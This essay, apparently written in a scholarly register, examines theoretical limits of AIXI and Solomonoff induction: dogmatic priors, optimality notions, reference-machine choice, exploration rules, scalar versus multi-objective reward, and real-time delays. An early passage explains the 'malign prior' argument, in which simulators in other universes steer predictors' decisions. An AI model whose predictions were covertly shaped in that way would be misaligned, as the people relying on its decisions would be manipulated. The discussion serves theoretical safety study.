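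A strict time limit also changes what the hypotheses describe. In the comments under Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one participant proposed restricting Solomonoff's method to programs below a certain length and running time. Its total loss would still exceed that of any efficient predictor in the class by only a limited amount. Another participant objected that such a limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because it is "insanely compute inefficient", and that the remaining hypotheses would not be scientific theories and might include predictors with goals of their own. The first replied that outside particle physics, most science is already a search for approximations that take little compute. A time-limited agent could therefore predict well without any hypothesis that describes the physics of its world.

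Ignoring running time may cause a stranger problem, according to an argument that Christiano made in 2016 and Mark Xu expanded in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). A short program may compute a universe in which intelligent life evolves after an immense number of steps, and the universal prior does not penalize those steps. The inhabitants could run many simulations of worlds like ours and alter what happens just after important decisions, to influence anyone who uses the universal prior to predict the future. Wyeth used to reject this argument, reasoning that the prior would give such simulators significant weight only if everyone should, but partly accepted it in 2025. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that the predictor runs on a computer, so a hypothesis of ordinary physics needs extra bits to specify that the percepts come from a robot's sensors and not, say, from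 the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about influencing decision-makers would already have singled out such places, which might save enough bits to offset those needed to describe their universe. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and provide vast computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that they control the percepts would also lose weight whenever an important moment passed without interference.

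### A prior that punishes disobedience

The fixed constant in the invariance theorem is no longer harmless when the agent's actions determine what it learns. This is the serious version of Tyler's fourth problem, that simplicity depends on the language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows this by constructing what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior.

The construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever", and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the agent's first departure from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever. They then give this environment most of the weight in a new mixture:

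$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture is still universal, because every environment in the class keeps some positive weight. Some reference machine produces it, and AIXI can run on that machine as on any other.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The weights on $\nu$ and $\xi$ are then 0.5 and 0.005, which give $\nu$ a share of about 99 percent. Suppose also that the left lever really pays 0.3 each time and the right lever would pay 0.9. Under $\nu$, pulling Right brings nothing, ever. Under $\xi$, it brings at most 1 per step. So the expected value of pulling Right is at most

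$$0.9901\times 0+0.0099\times 1=0.0099$$

per step. AIXI pulls Left, and continues to do so as long as it expects more than 0.01 per step from pulling Left. It never receives the 0.9.

No amount of experience with the left lever will correct this. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the environment $\nu$ and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio of 100 to 1. Only pulling Right could provide evidence to distinguish them, and AIXI does not try it because the expected loss is too great. It might leave $\pi$ only if the future reward it expected from following $\pi$ fell close to zero.

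The machine behind this prior can be similar to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters between the two. Running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes at most $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 bits in the example. The interpreter in the other direction takes about as many bits as a description of the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which may not be many for a policy as simple as "always pull Left". A tolerance of a few hundred bits, which is quite safe for prediction, may therefore allow machines that permanently fix an agent's behaviour.

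Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Its machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a list of instructions, one for each cycle. If the bit for a cycle is 1, the machine swaps the agent's actions, Left and Right. Every list has the same weight, so whichever lever the agent pulls, half the weight is on programs that treat it as the other lever. All policies then have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and has to be designed for one particular lifetime.

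The dogmatic prior also settles part of the open question, raised by Hutter in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), of whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's method. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ is a policy that gets only every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about $\pi$, AIXI follows it and averages a reward of one third per bit, while an agent that guessed at random would average one half. Solomonoff's method on the same machine would soon predict any simple sequence almost perfectly, because it sees each bit regardless of what it predicted.

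Any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI with its enormous hypothesis class, can have a dogmatic prior if its class includes environments with suitable threats. The problem disappears in one important case, when the agent can always get from any state to any other and looks further and further ahead as time passes. No mistake is permanent in such a world, so the agent has no reason to expect one wrong action to lose it everything.

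### Two kinds of optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The result holds on any reference machine, including those that give AIXI a dogmatic prior. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

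No policy, however clever, beats "always pull Left" in this sense. Any rival policy must choose a different action after some history. Leike and Hutter build an environment that repeats the percepts of that history and then checks the next action. If the action is Left, the reward is 1 forever, and otherwise it is 0 forever, so the rival does worse in this environment. The same method shows that no policy beats any other in this sense, even a foolish one.

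The environment is computable even if the policy it protects is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action rather than the whole policy. Restricting AIXI to much simpler environments wouldn't solve the problem, because a finite-state machine can carry out the same check.

AIXI also has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. This is true by definition, because AIXI maximises the weighted reward that the measure adds up. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI may score very badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is Left. Leike and Hutter choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which Left leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. On this measure, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that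 starts with another action scores close to 1.

Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing is rated almost the most intelligent agent possible. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that the measure can be unbiased only with a restricted choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The 2003 description of AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible needs a definition of "unbiased" that nobody has supplied.

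### The search for a natural machine

A natural reference machine would solve much of this. The most obvious way to define one is to require a short interpreter for it on some standard machine that everyone accepts, and perhaps also a short interpreter for the standard machine on it. But then the standard machine has to be chosen instead, and the bounds for the dogmatic prior suggest that this requirement would not exclude enough machines.

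In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a standard machine. Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, each more likely to simulate machines for which it has a short interpreter. If the process settled into a stationary distribution, the machines that came up most often could reasonably be called natural. Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists, and thought that other attempts to remove the constants would fail for the same reason.

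In the LessWrong thread, Legg proposed using the smallest machine, measured by its number of internal states and symbols. One universal Turing machine has only two states and three symbols, which leaves little room for hidden bias. A participant called Toby objected that counting states and symbols already assumes that Turing machines are the right kind of machine. Toby imagined a machine that has short programs only for things that look crazy to us and needs an astronomically long program just to add 1 to a number. Such a machine might be simple by its own measure, while Turing machines would be complicated.

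Legg had a good answer to the extreme case. If someone could build the bizarre machine as a simple physical device, an ordinary small machine could simulate its physics. The simulation would act as an interpreter, and it would be far shorter than the astronomical difference that Toby imagined, so no physically simple machine can differ from ordinary ones by that much. Toby held that this gives only simplicity relative to physics. The argument also limits the difference only to the length of a physical simulation, which is far more than the 7 bits in the dogmatic example.

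Tyler concluded that the search is misguided. *The One True Razor* argues that which of two strings is more probable depends on how they were produced as well as on the strings themselves, so different versions of Occam's razor suit different circumstances. On this view, a reference machine is a way to encode what one already knows about the world.

Even without a natural choice of machine, defenders of Solomonoff's method can reply that predictors on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this reply conflicts with the usual defence against the charge that the method is incomputable, which is that computers can approximate it. Eventual agreement depends on each universal prior giving every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. No computable predictor can do this for all its computable rivals,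 because a program can always output the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Two computable approximations may therefore disagree forever. Any version of AIXI that people could build would be computable, so even its predictions might depend permanently on the choice of machine.

### Whether refusing to explore is a fault

Wyeth doesn't regard the result on dogmatic priors as a serious obstacle to the theory. An idea can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so the choice of reference machine always encodes some knowledge rather than perfect ignorance. An agent whose knowledge implies that an experiment would probably be disastrous is right to refuse it, just as a person who believes a fence carries a lethal current is right not to test it by touching it.

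This is a good defence of AIXI's reasoning. If the right lever led to a reward of 0 forever, anyone would want the agent to leave it alone, and AIXI has seen no evidence that it doesn't. It is a weaker defence of AIXI as a definition of general intelligence, since anyone who makes it concedes that the formula can produce almost any behaviour until someone supplies a sensible prior.

Wyeth also suggests that AIXI's designers could remedy this by giving it a record of useful interactions instead of waiting for it to explore. This would work because AIXI learns correctly from whatever history it has. In the lever example, one recorded pull of Right with a reward of 0.9 would eliminate $\nu$, which allows only a reward of 0 after a departure from $\pi$.

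The record does not eliminate every similar threat. If it covers 1,000 steps, an environment in which pulling Right becomes disastrous from step 1,001 still fits it perfectly. On most ordinary machines, this environment has a small weight because its program has to specify when the danger begins, but a badly chosen machine could give it a large one. The remedy works well against the accidental biases a reasonable programming language might have, but less well against a machine designed to mislead the agent.

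### Agents that explore more

AIXI explores only if it expects the information to pay for itself, so a different rule for exploration can free an agent from a dogmatic prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) follows AIXI's kind of plan most of the time, but explores for a while whenever it expects to learn enough. Its expected reward approaches the best possible on average:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(V^*_k-V_k\bigr)\to 0.$$

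Here $V^*_k$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve from the agent's situation at step $k$, and $V_k$ is the value of the agent's own policy from there. The guarantee, called weak asymptotic optimality, holds in every environment in AIXI's hypothesis class and on every reference machine. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has no such guarantee. No agent can achieve the stronger guarantee that the gap itself, and not just its average, tends to 0 in every environment in so large a class.

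Thompson sampling can also break a dogmatic prior. It has the agent act on one randomly drawn environment at a time, which is how it frees reflective agents from their routines in matching pennies. In the lever example, $\nu$ has a share of 99 percent. If half of the remaining 1 percent is on environments in which Right is the better lever, the agent will draw one of these about once in 200 tries. It then pulls Right and gets a reward of 0.9, which removes the threat. Leike's thesis proves that the expected value of Thompson sampling approaches the optimal value in general environments. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, the total reward it loses by having to learn grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to 0.

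Peter Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proposed optimism instead. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment consistent with its history, so a threat has no influence as long as another hypothesis predicts more reward. If the agent considers $N$ deterministic environments, its expectations can fail at most $N-1$ times, because each failure rules out at least one environment. If nothing contradicts the favourable environment, the agent receives the reward it expected, which is at least as much as the true environment could offer. Sunehag and Hutter proved that such agents become optimal in the long run for any finite class of environments, but AIXI's class is infinite.

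These agents test the lever whether the threat is false or real. Suppose the second option is to jump off a cliff, after which the reward is 0 forever. BayesExp may have to take actions that are, by its own estimate, probably very harmful or dangerous, and the jump could be one of them. The jump does not violate the guarantee, because the best achievable value afterwards is 0 and the agent achieves it, so the gap between them is 0 at every later step. An agent can therefore satisfy weak asymptotic optimality by entering a trap and then acting optimally inside it. Leike and Hutter left open which criterion of optimality would be better.

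## One action and one reward at a time

A serial machine can simulate a parallel world, but Tyler's third objection also concerns how the agent exchanges actions and rewards with that world. In each cycle, the world does not change until AIXI outputs one action. AIXI then receives one reward, a number that has to cover everything that happened.

### Packing many rewards into one number

In the LessWrong debate, Tim Freeman argued that Hutter's reward symbols can come from an alphabet of any fixed size, so one symbol can carry as much detail as anyone wants. Tyler replied that a larger alphabet makes no difference if the reward is still a single quantity, and contrasted that quantity with an animal's millions of pain sensors, which all work at once. Freeman said that sixteen 64-bit numbers fit into one 1,024-bit number. Tyler replied that this doesn't work if the agent adds up its rewards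 and maximises the total, as AIXI does. Freeman, who had confused AIXI with another design, conceded the point and said that something outside AIXI would first have to combine everything into one utility.

Suppose a robot earns $a$ points for safety and $b$ points for cleaning in each cycle, and its designers combine them into the single reward $1000a+b$. Anyone who knows the formula can recover both numbers, but AIXI only compares totals, in which safety has 1,000 times the weight of cleaning. The pair (4, 0) gives 4,000 and the pair (3, 9) gives 3,009, so AIXI prefers the first, even if the owner would gladly give up one point of safety for nine of cleaning.

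The ranking is unreliable because the packed reward is a weighted sum in which a safety point is worth 1,000 cleaning points. Nine cleaning points per cycle add up to 1,800 over 200 cycles, which outweighs a safety point. AIXI would also accept a 0.5 percent risk of losing one safety point in exchange for nine cleaning points, since that risk lowers the expected reward by only 5.

### Many sensors, one objective

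Freeman could have given a better reply by pointing out that, although each reward is a single number, the observation that arrives with it can hold a million sensor readings. If the robot leans on a stove and its reward falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the observation can show which sensor became hot. Programs that link the drop to that sensor then predict later rewards better than programs that link it to something else.

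Tyler also pointed out in the comparison that an animal's pain sensors reflect what has injured its ancestors, which saves it some dangerous experiments. This is a real advantage, but it comes from the sensors' wiring, which designers can copy by calculating the reward from heat and pressure sensors. In another LessWrong discussion, Tyler accepted that multiple reward channels and inborn knowledge about pain don't exactly break utility-based models.

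The agent can still learn when the reward is even cruder than Hutter's. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaces every reward $r$ between 0 and 1 with a random bit that is 1 with probability $r$, which leaves the average reward unchanged. Catt proved that a Bayesian mixture over the resulting environments still learns to predict the true one.

Binary rewards can lose information, however. Suppose the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1, and it reveals that later rewards will average 1, 2/3 or 1/3 respectively. A single bit can't distinguish three cases, so no environment with binary rewards can give all three histories their correct values. The problem arises because the reward also carries information about later rewards, and it disappears if the observation carries that information instead. Catt proved that binary rewards can exactly represent values when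 neither later events nor the agent's policy depends on past rewards. Many standard models of reinforcement learning meet the condition on later events.

Sending a reward as several bits in succession brings back the packing problem. The binary number 100 is 4 and 011 is 3, but an agent that adds up the bits gets 1 from 100 and 2 from 011, so it ranks the smaller reward higher. Catt corrects this by giving each bit half the weight of the one before. The totals are then 1 and 0.75, which puts the rewards in the right order.

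### Which goals fit a single number

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that one number per cycle can express every goal a designer might have, because all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what this requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where a gamble assigns probabilities to possible histories. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms.

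| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy both matter, but nothing makes them comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Cleaning beats charging, charging beats waiting, waiting beats cleaning |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference | Clean as much as possible while keeping average energy use within a budget |
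| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any extra risk of injury, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Pull each lever once, in either order |

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify maximising expected utility. The fifth is new. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five if and only if some utility function $u$ represents them and has the form

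$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t$ is one step, $h$ is the history that follows it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The theorem determines the rewards only up to a positive scale factor, so doubling all of them changes nothing. A reward of 7 doesn't mean anything by itself, which is why *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats rewards as syntax.

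The lever goal shows why the fifth axiom is needed if each reward depends only on the current step. After Left, the better second pull is Right, and after Right it is Left. A reward that depends only on the second pull can't favour Right in one case and Left in the other. This restriction doesn't apply to AIXI, because its environments can base rewards on earlier actions and give a reward of 1 if the second pull differs from the first. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. Each reward is then the change in utility since the previous step. If the utility goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6. Calculating them requires a record of the whole history, which may be impractical for a real designer.

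The first four axioms restrict AIXI. A reasonable goal can violate independence. With an energy budget, for example, the owner might want as much cleaning as possible, provided that the average energy balance is at least 0.

| Plan | Cleaning | Energy balance | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A or C, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B or C, by coin toss | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

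The owner prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. No single reward can produce both preferences, because its expected value would rank the coin tosses in the same order as A and B. It is debatable whether the fault is in the reward or in the goal. A budget for average use makes sense for a fleet of robots that share a power supply, but less sense for one robot that might run out of power tonight.

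Strict priorities violate continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any additional chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. Building on a 1950s result by Melvin Hausner, they prove that such preferences need a pair of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers, which here measure safety, and compares the second only if the first are equal. The packed reward $1000a+b$ can't achieve this, because an agent maximizing it would accept a small enough risk for nine cleaning points. The same is true if 1000 is replaced by any other finite weight. To follow strict priorities, AIXI's formula would have to compare pairs instead of single totals.

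Such an agent might not be useful. If every way of cleaning a room carries a slightly different risk, the agent picks the safest one, even if it is safer by only a trillionth of a percent, and the amount of cleaning never affects the choice. Many owners who say that safety comes first would probably accept a large finite weight on safety once they saw this, but the theorem matters for those who wouldn't.

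### Animals with many drives

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly against reducing reward to a single number. They were replying to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. One of their objections is that a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Suppose a delivery robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for care, 0 for speed and 10 for care, or 4 for each. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more and the compromise scores 4, so the robot never chooses the compromise.

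This objection holds for weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The designers can wait until the end of the day and give the agent the lower of the two scores as its reward. The compromise then gets a reward of 4 and the extremes get 0. Such a reward still satisfies the first four axioms, since it assigns one utility to each history.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have no single objective. An animal in pain must respond at once, while a hungry one can wait hours or days to eat. Animals have several detectors for salt alone, in the mouth, the gut and the blood. Some brain regions may convert different benefits to a common scale, but the conversion changes with the animal's condition, since food is worth more to a hungry animal.

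*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) acknowledges that one reward can accommodate a changing exchange rate, because the state on which the reward depends can include hunger. The paper says the difficulty is that some drives set a minimum to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. One number can reward an animal for staying above a minimum, but "keep the chance of starving below 1 percent" limits an average, so it has the same problem as the energy budget. The paper also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals about different features, but this evidence is about how brains learn, and AIXI could receive the same details in its observations.

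Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about oversight. People rarely specify an objective correctly at the first attempt, and a single total reward doesn't show which trade-off the agent made. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that keeps the objectives separate could notice that it doesn't know the right trade-off and ask a person, or shut down. If the system used only a total, people reviewing the incident would learn only that the chosen action had the highest expected reward. This argument doesn't depend on whether a suitable total exists. AIXI's observations could contain the relevant facts, but nothing in its formula makes it report them.

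### When the world does not wait

Nothing happens in AIXI's world while AIXI chooses an action. This is harmless in the theory, because the ideal agent takes no time to choose, but it matters for any machine that approximates AIXI.

Suppose a robot has to grab parcels from a belt that moves at 2 metres per second, and its gripper can catch anything within 10 centimetres. If the robot takes half a second to decide, the parcel has moved a metre by the time the gripper closes, so the robot misses every parcel even though each decision was correct for the image it saw. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) imposes the same kind of delay on language models that control simulated robots. It runs the simulator forward for as long as the model thinks. At 30 frames per second, a model that thinks for two seconds acts on an image that is 60 frames old.

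*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) calls the usual arrangement turn-based. Ramstedt and Pal observe that researchers often preserve it artificially, by pausing a simulation or by making the agent's calculation take almost no time. In their real-time version, the agent has exactly one time step to choose an action, and its previous action takes effect during that step.

They proved that a turn-based environment can reproduce this delay. The trick is to make the pending action part of the state. If the world is in state $s$, the pending action is $a$ and the agent now selects $\hat a$, the next state and pending action have the probability

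$$\mathbf p\bigl(s',a'\mid s,a,\hat a\bigr)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }a'=\hat a,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The environment carries out the old action $a$ and puts the new one in its place in the queue. For AIXI, this is an ordinary environment program that holds each command for one cycle before carrying it out. A longer fixed delay needs a longer queue. AIXI's hypothesis class contains such programs, so AIXI could learn to aim a metre ahead of the parcel without identifying its own slowness as the cause.

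Ramstedt and Pal also proved the converse, that a real-time environment can reproduce turn-taking if it keeps a record of whose turn it is. In practice, though, a standard learning algorithm did worse on the delayed versions of the control tasks they tested. They attribute this to the algorithm having to learn from data how the queue works. An algorithm they designed with the queue built in did better.

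### Delay that depends on the agent's own thinking

The method fails if the robot thinks for 0.2 seconds about an easy parcel and 0.8 seconds about a hard one. The easy parcel moves 0.4 metres in that time and the hard one 1.6 metres, but the gripper tolerates a timing error of only 0.05 seconds either way. The same command therefore succeeds or fails depending on how long the robot took to produce it. An AIXI hypothesis receives the command as input but not the time spent producing it, much as it doesn't receive the heat of the computation in Soares's game.

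A random delay from an unreliable radio link wouldn't cause this problem, because its probabilities don't depend on the agent's program. AIXI could also learn a rough pattern in its own delays, such as commands arriving late when the belts are crowded. To predict the delays exactly, though, a hypothesis would have to run the agent's program and count its steps. No program can do this for AIXI, and no program within AIXItl's limits can do it for AIXItl. Even an exact forecast wouldn't let the agent think for less time.

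Engineers can make the delay constant again by holding every command until 0.8 seconds have passed. The robot can then learn to aim 1.6 metres ahead, but it responds to every parcel as slowly as it does to the hardest one. With AIXItl, every command would have to wait until the entire enormous search had finished.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose its delay. They define the agent as a procedure that runs in time, instead of a function from states to actions. In their versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a small network called a gate gives a slower planner one to four frames. A fast reflex policy controls the game while the planner runs, and the planned action takes effect in the last of those frames.

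Muppidi and colleagues treat each period of planning as one long action for the gate to choose. This makes the planner part of the environment, so the gate faces an ordinary decision problem. Using a queue of pending actions would be awkward, because the state would have to record which delay the agent had chosen and how much of it had passed, while the reflex policy kept acting.

But the gate also takes time, and if it ran a long calculation to decide how long to plan, the game would continue in the meantime. Muppidi and colleagues avoid this problem in practice because one pass through the gate takes orders of magnitude less computation than planning. In five games, including timed versions of Hex and Go, the gate did better than any fixed amount of planning. AIXI could replace the planner in this design, but a gate that ran AIXI's own calculation would need a faster gate in front of it.

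An agent may learn bad habits if its training environment pauses while it deliberates. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a toy experiment in which agents had tasks with deadlines and five levels of deliberation, where slower levels were more accurate. One agent learned in a setting where deliberation took no time, and the other in a setting where it did. Both then faced real deadlines.

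| | Learned with free deliberation | Learned with timed deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Used the slowest level | 93.6% | 21.2% |
| Ran out of time | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Succeeded | 16.1% | 46.7% |

The first agent learned correctly, since the slowest level was best in the world it had learned from. AIXI's formula builds in the same assumption and has no levels to choose from.

Current language models face this trade-off too. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes environments that advance at fixed intervals and apply an empty action if the model is still reasoning. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which tests leading models on such tasks, uses Tetris to explain what they need to learn. A model can compare placements at length while a piece is high above the stack, but it has to decide faster as the piece comes down, because it also needs time to move the piece into place.

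### Many limbs and many copies

The designers of a robot that moves both arms at once can define each combination of movements as one action, so the robot doesn't need two action channels. A robot with 20 joints and four settings for each has $4^{20}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. AIXI can search any finite list, so in the theory one large action alphabet is enough. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own model, in which an agent can trigger any set of actions at the same moment. They find this notation clearer for describing how actions overlap, but they don't claim that it can express more than a standard model with an enlarged state.

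Sultan Majeed and Hutter showed in 2021 how to also replace each action from the large alphabet with a string of binary decisions, with blank observations in between. Moving the 20 joints then takes 40 decisions. Catt proved that a Bayesian agent can still learn its environment in this form. But the agent has to plan 40 times as many steps ahead to cover the same period, and the world must pause until the agent has made all 40 decisions.

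The agent can manage movements that take different lengths of time if the cycle is short, because it can choose in every cycle whether each arm continues or stops. In a simulated patrol by Li and colleagues, an agent that could interrupt its routine at any moment dealt with 90.9 percent of alarms, while one that had to finish its current task first dealt with 51.5 percent. However, a shorter cycle would give a physical approximation of AIXI less time to think before each action.

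Encoding all of an agent's actions in one alphabet is not enough when its parts can't share what they see in time. Suppose one copy of an agent runs on Earth and another on Mars, and radio signals take several minutes to travel between them. In each one-second cycle, a screen on Earth shows Left or Right at random, and both copies get a reward of 1 if both pull that lever. A single AIXI that chose both pulls after seeing the screen would expect a reward of 1 every time. The copy on Mars can only guess, so the real average is 0.5. The designers could lengthen the cycle until every signal had arrived, but then the copies could act only once every several minutes. Otherwise, each copy needs its own history and has to treat the other as part of its environment, and AIXI's hypothesis class has no exact model of the other copy.
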